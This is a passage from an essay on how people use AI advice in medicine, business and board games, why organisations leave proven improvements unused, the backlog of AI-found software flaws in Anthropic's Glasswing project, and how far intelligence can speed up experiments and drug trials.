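Here $w$ is the share of decisions where the person is wrong and the adviser is right, and $r$ is how often the person then accepts the correction. $v$ is the share where the person is right and the adviser is wrong, and $s$ is how often the person then keeps the right answer. In this experiment $w$ was 23.2 percent and $v$ was 6.5 percent. The physicians accepted 64.3 percent of the good corrections ($r$) and resisted 64.6 percent of the bad ones ($s$). The formula gives a gain of 12.6 percentage points, close to the physicians' actual gain of 11.8 points.

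A physician who always knew when to follow the assistant's advice would have scored 94 percent. One who always followed it would have scored about 87.5 percent, so on these questions the physicians did worse by judging when to follow the assistant than they would have done by always following it.

The formula also gives some idea of what would happen with a much better adviser. If the adviser were never wrong, $v$ would be zero, and only the rate of accepting corrections would matter. A physician who is wrong 29 percent of the time and accepts 64 percent of corrections would still be wrong about 10 percent of the time. People might accept more corrections from an adviser they knew had a perfect record.

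### Too little trust and too much

In one experiment, physicians ignored about a third of the good corrections, which suggests too little trust, and gave in to about a third of the bad ones, which suggests too much.

Citations are supposed to let people check an answer, but the sources that the assistant displayed also made its wrong answers more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each source supported the assistant's answer. When a physician thought at least one did, acceptance of good corrections rose from 34.0 to 76.9 percent, but resistance to bad advice fell from 92.0 to 34.8 percent. The drop in resistance is large, though the 34.8 percent comes from only 23 cases in which a physician had the right answer and saw a wrong one that appeared to have support. The physician switched to the wrong answer in 15 of them.

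A radiology experiment found a subtler mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the simplest version of the experiment, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions.

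The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. This improved their accuracy when the AI's prediction had high confidence and reduced it when the prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimates as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a condition, sees a shadow on the X-ray, and raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The AI's estimate from the same X-ray is also 3 to 1. If both estimates rest on the same shadow, the AI's adds no new evidence and the answer should stay at 75 percent. A radiologist who treats the AI's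 estimate as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again and reaches 9 to 1, or 90 percent. One who makes both errors, and gives the AI only half its proper weight, multiplies the odds by the square root of 3 and reaches about 5.2 to 1, or 84 percent, which is still too high.

The paper proves that underrating the AI would never by itself leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI, but counting the same evidence twice can. Double counting doesn't depend on the adviser's manner or reputation, and more trust in the AI would make it worse. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct the errors, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the finding about how people combine evidence is more likely to last than the comparison of accuracy.

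### Telling good advice from bad

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. To compare very different tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

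When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. Two tasks from a single study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show this contrast well. The table below lists them with the medical experiments.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
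| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | About 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Naming a relevant condition (Bean and colleagues) | Just under 50%, with web search | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the AI's mistakes. For example, people who know birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one. But hardly anyone can spot a fake hotel review, so people who overruled the AI on reviews were mostly replacing its judgement with a less reliable one.

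Everyone with a superhuman adviser would be in the position of the hotel-review readers. The pooled results imply that people would waste some of the adviser's ability but still gain from it, since AI help improved people's performance most when the AI was better than they were at the task. Forecasting fits this pattern. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in which language-model assistants made human forecasts 23 percent more accurate.

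Business advice is harder to judge than hotel reviews, because nobody knows the right answer even afterwards. In 2023 Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave 322 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser over WhatsApp and compared them with 318 who did not get one. The entrepreneurs sold food, clothes and farm produce, among other things, and asked the adviser about practical problems. One coffee vendor asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay.

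*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the AI adviser's average effect on revenue and profit was too small to distinguish from zero. But entrepreneurs whose businesses were performing below the median at the start did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser. Those above the median may have done more than 15 percent better, though the evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss.

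The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions. Otis and colleagues give the example of an owner who might be advised, in the same reply, to cut prices or to rent out new gaming accessories. Cutting prices is easy and generic, but it can eat up a small shop's profit. Renting out accessories is the better idea, but it suits one particular business, and the owner has to recognise that.

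This result casts doubt on the idea that cheap expert advice helps most where expertise is scarcest. The adviser ran on GPT-4 and gave advice of mixed quality. A better one would presumably leave out the bad suggestions, but it would still need to know about the shop, which again depends on asking the right questions.

In the pooled experiments, showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average, so more explanation is not an obvious remedy. Taking the choice away from individuals may work better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Combining the diagnoses of doctors and AI systems gave better results than either group alone, because the two made different mistakes, and nobody had to decide whether to believe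 the AI. But if the AI were far better than the doctors, human opinions might mostly add errors, and combining them would no longer help.

### When distrust is reasonable

Some of this distrust was sensible, since only a third of the conditions that the Oxford chatbots suggested were on the doctors' list. One participant held back a symptom to see whether the chatbot's suggestion would fit it, which is a reasonable way to test an unfamiliar source of advice. Another trusted the chatbot for a poor reason, which was that it "seemed pretty confident".

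People also have good reason to be cautious about more recent products. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined 960 responses, based on variations of 60 cases, from the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if friends or family had played down the symptoms, usually towards less urgent care.

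A tool's good record on easy cases is weak evidence that it will handle hard ones, and patients usually can't tell which kind of case they have. Someone who tested this tool by describing a stroke, an easy case, would have concluded that it was reliable.

The number of answers a person can check also matters. Suppose one adviser is right 95 percent of the time and another is right 60 percent of the time, and they sound equally sure. If a user checks ten typical answers from each, the good adviser will get at least nine right about 91 percent of the time, and the poor one less than 5 percent of the time. Ten checked answers are enough to tell them apart fairly well. But a person asking about one worrying headache gets only one answer, and may have to act before learning whether it was right.

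A superhuman adviser would make some of this worse. Its most valuable advice would surprise people, but a broken or dishonest adviser would also give surprising advice. A user who couldn't follow the reasoning would have to rely on the adviser's track record, which other people would have to keep and publish. Patients already depend on such records when they take a drug without understanding its chemistry. Mathematical results are easier to trust because a computer can check a proof that no person has understood, but most advice about health or business can't be checked this way.

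So a person could make a serious mistake by refusing superhuman advice, even if the refusal was reasonable given what they knew at the time. Letting the system act directly would avoid these refusals, but someone would have to decide to trust it to do so.

### Learning from Go and chess programs

The most encouraging evidence comes from board games, where machines have been superhuman for years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice.

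Professional players began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and those new moves became associated with better play. Players can't consult a program during a serious game, so they must have learned something and remembered it.

The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since other things about professional Go may have changed at the same time. And because a program did the grading, players who imitated programs might have scored well partly for playing like it. But the grading program is far stronger than any person, so playing like it is probably a good way to win.

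Go players chose their own ways of learning from programs. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a more deliberate approach using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess without studying human games. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans. They discarded patterns that also appeared in human games and, of the rest, kept those that helped a second program choose better moves. They then made puzzles from chess positions that illustrated each remaining idea.

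Four of the world's best grandmasters solved a set of chess puzzles unaided, saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same positions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Together, they got 13 of 52 puzzles correct before seeing the analysis and 24 of 52 afterward.

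In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where an enemy pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to another square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that second square. The seemingly pointless detour lured the pawn forward, which weakened the defence around the opposing king. In one line of play, this weakness even made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster understood it and agreed that the detour was clever.

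The experiment was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last round. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The lessons also didn't always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed some of the finer points behind it, then chose wrongly in a later puzzle based on the same idea. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but rejected it, perhaps because it broke rules they had followed for years. Even after the lesson, the players disagreed with AlphaZero more than half the time.

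### Why the games were different

A Go or chess player finds out within hours whether a plan led to a win, a loss or a draw. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because checking who is right is much easier there than at the frontiers of science or medicine. Players can also ask a program how it would have answered any move they would rather have played. Over a few months they can check thousands of its judgements, far more than the ten that separated the good adviser from the poor one in the example above.

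Professionals also have a strong reason to make the effort, because their rivals are studying the same programs. The Oxford participants earned £2.25 for taking part and were not ill. It is hard to know how much that mattered, because a real patient would care more about the answer but would also be frightened and possibly in pain.

The studies also differ in length. Most of the experiments on advice gave people a few minutes with an unfamiliar tool, while the Go study covers years of practice. The Kenyan trial lasted months, but business owners get less clear feedback than Go players do. If sales fall after a price cut, the cause could be the price cut, a new competitor or the weather.

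The grandmasters also had advantages that few people have. The researchers had filtered out the ideas that looked hardest to teach, and the grandmasters were already close enough to the program's level to follow the rest. A beginner would not understand the same lesson. The Kenyan result was similar, in that advice helped the people who were already doing well.

Radiology offers a test of whether people can learn in a similar way at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the program flagged, but this fell to 12 percent by the second year. They still varied widely, with some rejecting half of the program's findings and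 others accepting nearly all of them.

The radiologists followed the program's advice more often as they gained experience with it, but the proportion of patients who died did not change. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, and the speed of diagnosis stayed about the same. The radiologists may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have become too busy to question its advice.

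## Why do organisations and governments leave known solutions unused?

A company or city government may fail to make a change even when everyone involved agrees it would be an improvement. This differs from the case of a radiologist who considers a sound finding and rejects it.

Few researchers check what happens to a proven improvement after the study that proved it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) collects results from several who did and adds a new study.

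| Who could adopt the change | The change | What counted as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sites of an American car-rental firm | Prices that vary with the age of the car | Using such prices | 0% |
| Football makers in Pakistan | A less wasteful way of cutting panels | Making more than 1,000 balls with it | 14% |
| 41 organisations with grants from USAID, the American aid agency | Tested products and programmes, such as home solar systems | Reaching over a million people | 24% |
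| City departments in the United States | Better-worded letters and emails | Still using them two to six years later | 27% |
| Brazilian municipalities | Reminder letters to taxpayers | Using them a year later | 36% |
| Indian textile plants | 38 standard management practices | Share of practices in place nine years later | 46% |
| Central ministries in China | 633 policies tried first in some regions | National roll-out | 54% |

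These rates aren't comparable, since reaching a million people is much harder than rewording a letter. Some of the changes probably weren't worth adopting, because not every Chinese policy can have done well in its regional trial. But organisations also left several cheap, well-tested changes unused. The reasons differ, and a more intelligent adviser would help with some of them much more than with others.

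### Inertia

The American cities are a useful case because they faced few of the usual obstacles. Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team ran 73 randomised trials with departments in 30 cities. The team specialises in "nudges", small changes in wording or design that influence what people do without forcing them. In one trial, some drivers with overdue traffic fines got the city's usual letter and others got a simpler one.

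City staff helped design the new versions, which cost very little, and the partners dealt with any political objections before each trial began. On average, the nudges raised the target outcome, such as the share of people who paid on time, by 1.9 percentage points from 15 percent.

Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department to ask whether it still used the nudge. Departments still used the nudges from 20 of the 73 trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30 percent of the nudges that had clearly worked, 25 percent of those with a gain small enough to be due to chance, and 25 percent of those that had seemed to do worse than the alternative. They adopted 38 percent of the nudges in the third with the largest effects and 17 percent in the third with the smallest, but with so few trials that difference could be due to chance.

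Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. Departments kept the improved version of an existing letter in 14 of 21 cases, but kept a letter created for the trial in only 6 of 52. That is a gap of 55 percentage points, while academics and nudge specialists had predicted 11.

The researchers attribute this to organisational inertia. When a letter already goes out every month, someone has the job of sending it, and changing the wording is easy. A new letter needs a list of addresses, a date and a person responsible for it, and after the trial nobody had that job. Departments that dropped a new letter sent nothing in its place.

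Other explanations fit less well. Printing costs can't explain the gap, because it was similar for emails. Differences between well-run and badly run cities can't explain it either, because it also appeared within the same city. Departments with an existing letter were not chosen at random, so some hidden difference could still be responsible. However, the gap did not shrink when the researchers controlled for other features of the trials.

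The researchers also asked city employees what would most help them adopt nudges that had worked. Employees rated a decision by their leaders to make adoption a priority as a key factor, ahead of funding, staffing and training. They ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last. The researchers estimate that the cities improved the outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points, compared with 2.70 if they had fully adopted the effective nudges.

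So an adviser that only wrote better letters would have added little in most of these departments. One that also kept the address list and sent the letters every month might have recovered much of the loss, but those tasks need reliable software more than great intelligence. It is less clear what an adviser could do about priorities. Leaders have time for only so many proposals, and a machine that produced ten times as many good ones would mostly add to the backlog unless leaders also trusted it to rank them.

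### Incentives

Sialkot, in Pakistan, is a centre of football manufacturing. Workers cut the hexagons and pentagons for a traditional ball from sheets of artificial leather. Regular pentagons don't fit together without gaps, so some material always goes to waste. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe inventing a cutting technology that wasted less and giving it to a random selection of firms. Nearly all the firms stood to gain, but after 15 months very few were using it.

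The researchers suspected that the problem was how the firms paid their workers. Cutters and printers typically earn a fixed amount per piece, so they gain nothing from saving material, and the new method slowed them down at first.

This can block a good idea, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a cutter who earns $100 a month would lose $10 from lower output while learning a new method, and the method would save the owner $40 a month on material. The owner could pay him that $10 and still gain. But the owner doesn't do the cutting, so he asks the cutter whether the new method is any good. Atkin and colleagues found that workers resisted in several ways, including misleading owners about the technology's value.

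In a second experiment, Atkin and colleagues offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use the technology. This payment was small for the firm but significantly increased adoption. Atkin and colleagues also found that the skill of managers and workers, the size of the firm and the quality of its footballs did not explain which firms adopted the technology.

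The payment compensated the workers, but it also let the owner see the method working, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Either way, the remedy was cheap, and outsiders thought of it. Sialkot is therefore an encouraging case for a superhuman adviser, which could examine how a firm pays its workers and propose a similar arrangement along with the new tool. Compensation would cost far more where a change eliminates jobs, as Fukuyama's water workers fear, because a month's pay is reasonable for learning a new method but not for losing a career.

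### Missing knowledge

In both of these cases, the organisation already had the solution. But two other experiments show that organisations sometimes do lack information.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave a group of Indian textile plants several months of free help from management consultants. The consultants introduced standard practices in quality control, stock-keeping, staffing and sales. Factories elsewhere had used many of these practices for decades. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with plants that had received only a short assessment. Many owners had not known about the practices or had not believed they would be profitable.

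The consultants explained the practices and also helped put them in place, so the 17 percent measures more than the value of information. The plants also had to maintain the practices to keep the gains. Nine years later they had 46 percent of the practices in place, according to figures that DellaVigna and colleagues collected. Practices lapsed partly because managers left and directors were short of time.

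To test the value of information more directly, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a random selection of Brazilian mayors about publicly available research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. This made a municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, but most municipalities were still not using them a year later.

Learning that a solution exists may change behaviour more than learning that it works slightly better than expected. This could reconcile the Brazilian result with the American one, where better evidence hardly mattered. The American departments had all helped to run a trial of the letter, so they knew about it whatever the result. Many of the Brazilian mayors presumably had not known about the research.

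Inertia seems to have played a part in Brazil too. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed Hjort's data and found that the information had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of communication. They caution that another model could also explain the pattern.

The Indian case is the better guide to what AI could add. Few small manufacturers can afford months of consultants' time, but AI could give similar advice to all of them at once. However, the struggling Kenyan businesses did worse with an AI adviser, because their owners got plenty of advice and followed the wrong parts of it. The Indian consultants worked inside the factories and could see which practices suited each one.

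### When nobody wants to move first

Sometimes each organisation knows the solution and would gain from it, but only if others adopt it as well. For example, two hospitals might store patients' records in different formats. A shared format would save both money, but a hospital that switches alone pays for the change and still can't exchange records. The table gives each hospital's yearly benefit in millions of dollars, with the first hospital's figure first.

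| | Second hospital keeps its format | Second hospital switches |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital keeps its format | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| First hospital switches | 0, 2 | 5, 5 |

Both directors know the payoffs in this table and prefer the outcome where each hospital gets 5. But if the first director expects the second not to switch, the first hospital would get 0 instead of 2 by switching. The second director reasons the same way, so both keep their old formats. Economists call this a coordination failure.

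How confident does a director need to be? If the other hospital switches with probability $p$, switching brings an average of $5p$, while keeping the old format brings 2 for certain. Switching is worthwhile when

$5p > 2$, or $p > 0.4$

This condition is fairly easy to meet with two hospitals but becomes demanding in larger groups. Suppose the new format is worthwhile only if all ten hospitals in a group switch. If each of the other nine is 90 percent likely to switch, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine do is only 39 percent. That is just below the threshold, so a cautious director keeps the old format even though each of the other hospitals is very likely to switch.

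The directors already agree that the shared format is better, so more proof would not help. Each needs assurance that the others will switch too. A contract that takes effect only when all ten have signed would provide it, because signing early would then carry no risk. A health ministry could also set a deadline for everyone, or an engineer could write a cheap program that converts one format into the other, so that a hospital can switch alone. A capable machine could write both the contract and the converter, so pure coordination failures are among the most promising cases for greater intelligence.

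### When a solution has losers

The two hospitals would have a conflict of interest if the second earned money by licensing its old format to clinics. Suppose that switching would take the first hospital from 2 to 7 and the second from 2 to 1. The total would double from 4 to 8, but the second hospital would lose, so its director would block the change if possible, even if reassured that the first hospital would switch.

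When a change would help one organisation but harm another, the failure to adopt it can look from outside like a coordination failure, because in both cases a better arrangement exists and nothing happens. An agreement to move together helps with a coordination failure, but when one side would lose from the change, the agreement also has to include compensation. If one hospital would gain 5 from the change and another would lose 1, any payment between 1 and 5 from the first to the second would leave both better off.

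Such deals fail for several reasons even when the gains would cover the losses. The winner may break a promise to pay once the change is irreversible. The loser may exaggerate the loss to get a bigger payment. When the losers are thousands of households or small traders, somebody has to find them and decide how much each is owed. And there are some losses nobody will admit to in a negotiation, such as an official's loss of influence over who gets a contract.

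Sometimes a change creates no surplus to share. If the second hospital stood to lose 6, the losses would exceed the gains, and on these figures its director would be right to block the change. An outside expert who sees only the technical advantages could easily mistake the director's refusal for inertia.

### The backlog of software flaws

In 2026, AI made one step of the process of securing software much faster, but other people had to do the rest. In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. The company has also been scanning open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) gives the following figures for the open-source work up to 2 November.

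| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without review by an outside firm, so not all reports went through the same stages. After a patch comes out, users still have to install it.

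A week later, the security company VulnCheck published a more critical count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, it counted only 217 marked fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed. Most of the other entries were duplicates or withdrawn. VulnCheck found that the number marked fixed had risen by just 15 since September, while the models had produced nearly 12,000 more findings.

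KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, compares the two counts. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and ended its review with an advertisement for its products.

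The two counts differ in trend as well as in total. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched. By November the dashboard listed 629, an increase of 208, while the ledger added 15 over roughly the same period, so repairs had probably not stalled. The number of reports waiting for a fix rose from 2,096 in Garrity's September review to 4,866 in November. This suggests that more than half had been waiting for only about two months, though Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and the dates are uncertain. Even by the dashboard's higher count, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

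Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, explains that progress used to be limited by finding software flaws, but was now limited by how fast people could check, report and patch them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) repeated that the company was short of people to check its findings.

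Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In the May update, Anthropic reports that business customers used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives an even larger figure for Anthropic's own systems. The numbers are not directly comparable, because an "issue" inside one company may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used program. Still, the difference in speed makes sense, because a company that fixes its own code gets the benefit and needs nobody else's permission, while a volunteer gives up free time for work that mostly benefits strangers.

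Some reports lead to no patch because they don't describe a security flaw. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports for this reason, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. In Garrity's September data, Claude rated 91.5 percent of findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent of the same findings that highly. Each mistaken or exaggerated report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real one.

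KIberblick runs its own small AI search for software flaws and checks each finding before reporting it. By its count, maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported. The sample is small and the projects may have been easier cases, but careful checking plausibly gets a larger share of reported flaws fixed.

Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault's article appeared on 11 November. The nearest thing to a reply was a policy change five days later, which does not mention VulnCheck. From January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days, down from 90, to deal with a serious flaw before Anthropic makes it public, and 45 days for other flaws. The company argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw won't stay secret for long. It promises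 to include a patch or temporary remedy with each report where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

Shorter deadlines may change what maintainers work on first, but they don't give anyone more time. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic and six other organisations to help maintainers sort and fix the reported problems. SecurityWeek mentions a further $35 million in Claude credits from Anthropic for organisations that help maintainers. The credits pay for more use of Claude, which helps only if Claude can take over some of the maintainers' work.

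A superhuman system could probably ease this bottleneck, since much of it consists of mental tasks such as confirming that a flaw is real, judging its severity, spotting duplicates and writing a patch that doesn't break anything else. The system should do all of these well, and a maintainer would have a much easier job with one tested patch than with ten doubtful reports. But someone with authority over the code would still have to accept the patch, and a careful maintainer would want good reasons before accepting thousands of changes from a system that had recently been wrong about 19 of 34 reports.

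### What a better adviser could add

The field studies suggest that a superhuman adviser could help with organisations as well as technology. It could design payments like the one in Sialkot, and work out from tax and employment records who would lose from a reform and by how much. It could draft an agreement that takes effect only when everyone has signed. It could compare thousands of versions of a plan and find one that leaves out the street or tax that would have provoked the most resistance. Skilled negotiators and civil servants already do this work, but there are few of them, and small towns rarely have any.

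There is some evidence that machines can help people reach agreement. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which small groups in Britain discussed contested political questions. A language model read the members' opinions and drafted a statement that the whole group might support. Participants preferred its drafts to those human mediators wrote, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, participants did not have to give anything up to agree on a statement, and it is harder to get agreement from someone who has to give up money or a job.

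Economic theory also shows a limit on what any mediator can achieve. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no set of rules can guarantee that two parties make every worthwhile deal if each knows privately what a deal is worth to them, both are free to walk away, and no outsider subsidises them. Each has a reason to misstate that value, because the winner can pay less compensation by understating the gain and the loser can collect more by overstating the loss.

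The size of the problem depends on the case. In one example, a reform's gain to one side and its loss to the other are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Ideally, the reform would go ahead whenever the gain exceeded the loss, but even the best possible rules allow it only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least $25. These rules block about 44 percent of worthwhile reforms, but those are the ones with the smallest net benefit, so the two sides still get about 84 percent of the total possible benefit.

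So in this example a perfect mediator would achieve a lot, but not everything. It could do better if it learned the true figures some other way, perhaps by studying how each side had behaved in the past. People might then refuse to let it mediate, particularly if they suspected it would pass on what it had learned.

Some questions would remain even if everyone told the truth. In the hospital example, any payment between $1 million and $5 million a year makes both sides better off, and no calculation shows that $2 million is right and $4 million is wrong. The directors might accept an even split or an arbitrator's ruling, but that would still be their choice. Similarly, an adviser can tell a city how much a new water main would benefit each district, but not how much weight to give the poorest district.

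Promises of compensation can also be hard to believe. A government can offer displaced workers ten years of payments, but the workers know that the next government may stop paying. An adviser could suggest putting the money into a protected fund before the reform begins. That would make the promise easier to believe, but the government would have to find the money at the start.

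## How far can intelligence speed up experiments and construction?

Even after a city has settled every argument over a new water main, it still has to wait for crews to build it. Part of the wait comes from materials such as concrete, which hardens so slowly that engineers usually rate ordinary mixes by their strength 28 days after pouring. Part may come from a backlog at the permit office, or from a pipe factory that has already sold this year's output. People could shorten the permit and factory delays, at least in principle.

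| What takes time | The physical part | The part people could change |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | Many human cells in a dish divide about once a day | Waiting for a free incubator or for Monday morning |
| Following patients | A direct test of five-year survival takes five years | Slow recruitment, paperwork, the choice of what to measure |
| Pouring concrete | Ordinary concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength | Permits, inspections, crews that work one shift a day |
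| Making large machines | Casting, assembling and testing a big transformer takes months | Order books that are full for years |

Even the physical delays depend on the method. Builders can pay more for cement that hardens within hours, or buy pipe sections that a factory cast while crews were still digging the trench.

### Fewer rounds of testing

Suppose a biologist has to grow 1,000 cells into a million. That takes ten doublings, or about ten days at one doubling a day. A second incubator lets the biologist run two experiments at once, but each still takes ten days. The waiting adds up when every experiment depends on the result of the one before:

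total time = number of rounds × time per round

If each round of an experiment takes ten days because cells need that long to grow, twenty rounds would take 200 days. A system that learned enough from each result to need only five rounds would finish in 50 days, with the cells growing no faster. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can compare earlier results with the competing hypotheses on a scale no investigator could match, and design a more informative next experiment.

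A prediction can sometimes replace an experiment. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts in minutes the shape of a protein that could take a laboratory months or years to work out. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs in science cluster in fields that already had good data. A superhuman system might need fewer examples, but nobody knows how many fewer.

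Researchers can also shorten trials by measuring something that changes sooner than the outcome they care about. HIV trials became much quicker once doctors could count the virus in a patient's blood instead of waiting for illness or death. But a treatment can improve the early measure and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that this would prevent sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A better reasoner might have doubted the theory earlier, but a trial was still needed to show that the drugs were killing people.

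### Drug trials

Intelligence could help produce new medicines by finding drugs faster and by preventing failures in trials. As a simplified example, suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it in people takes six. A machine that found drugs instantly would cut the total from ten years to six. Now suppose a machine chose candidates well enough to raise the success rate in trials from 10 percent to 50 percent. Each drug would still spend six years in trials, but the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs.

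The real figures are less favourable on time. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the American trade group BIO and two partners, gives industry-wide averages. For comparison, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted results for drugs from companies specialising in AI.

| Stage | Average length | Share that pass, all drugs | Share that passed, AI-discovered drugs |
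|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52.0% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase II: early evidence that it works | 3.6 years | 28.9% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase III: large comparison | 3.3 years | 57.8% | Too few to judge |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 90.6% | Too few to judge |

The four stages take 10.5 years on average, not six, so with these figures instant discovery would cut the total only from 14.5 years to 10.5. Multiplying the four industry pass rates gives an overall success rate of 7.9 percent, close to the 10 percent in the example.

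Raising the overall success rate of drugs to 50 percent would be hard. Even if every drug passed phase II, failures at the other three stages would limit overall success to 27 percent. Reaching 50 percent would require an average pass rate of 84 percent across all four stages. If AI-discovered drugs keep their early record and then do as well as other drugs in the remaining stages, about 18 percent would succeed, more than double the current rate.

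That early record is stronger for phase I than for phase II. If each drug had a 52 percent chance of passing phase I, 21 out of 24 would almost never pass, although the companies may have picked safer biological targets. In phase II, a company with average candidates would get at least four passes out of ten about a third of the time. Phase II is where most drugs fail, often because the drug does what its designers intended but the disease doesn't respond. Avoiding such failures takes a better understanding of human disease, not just better chemistry.

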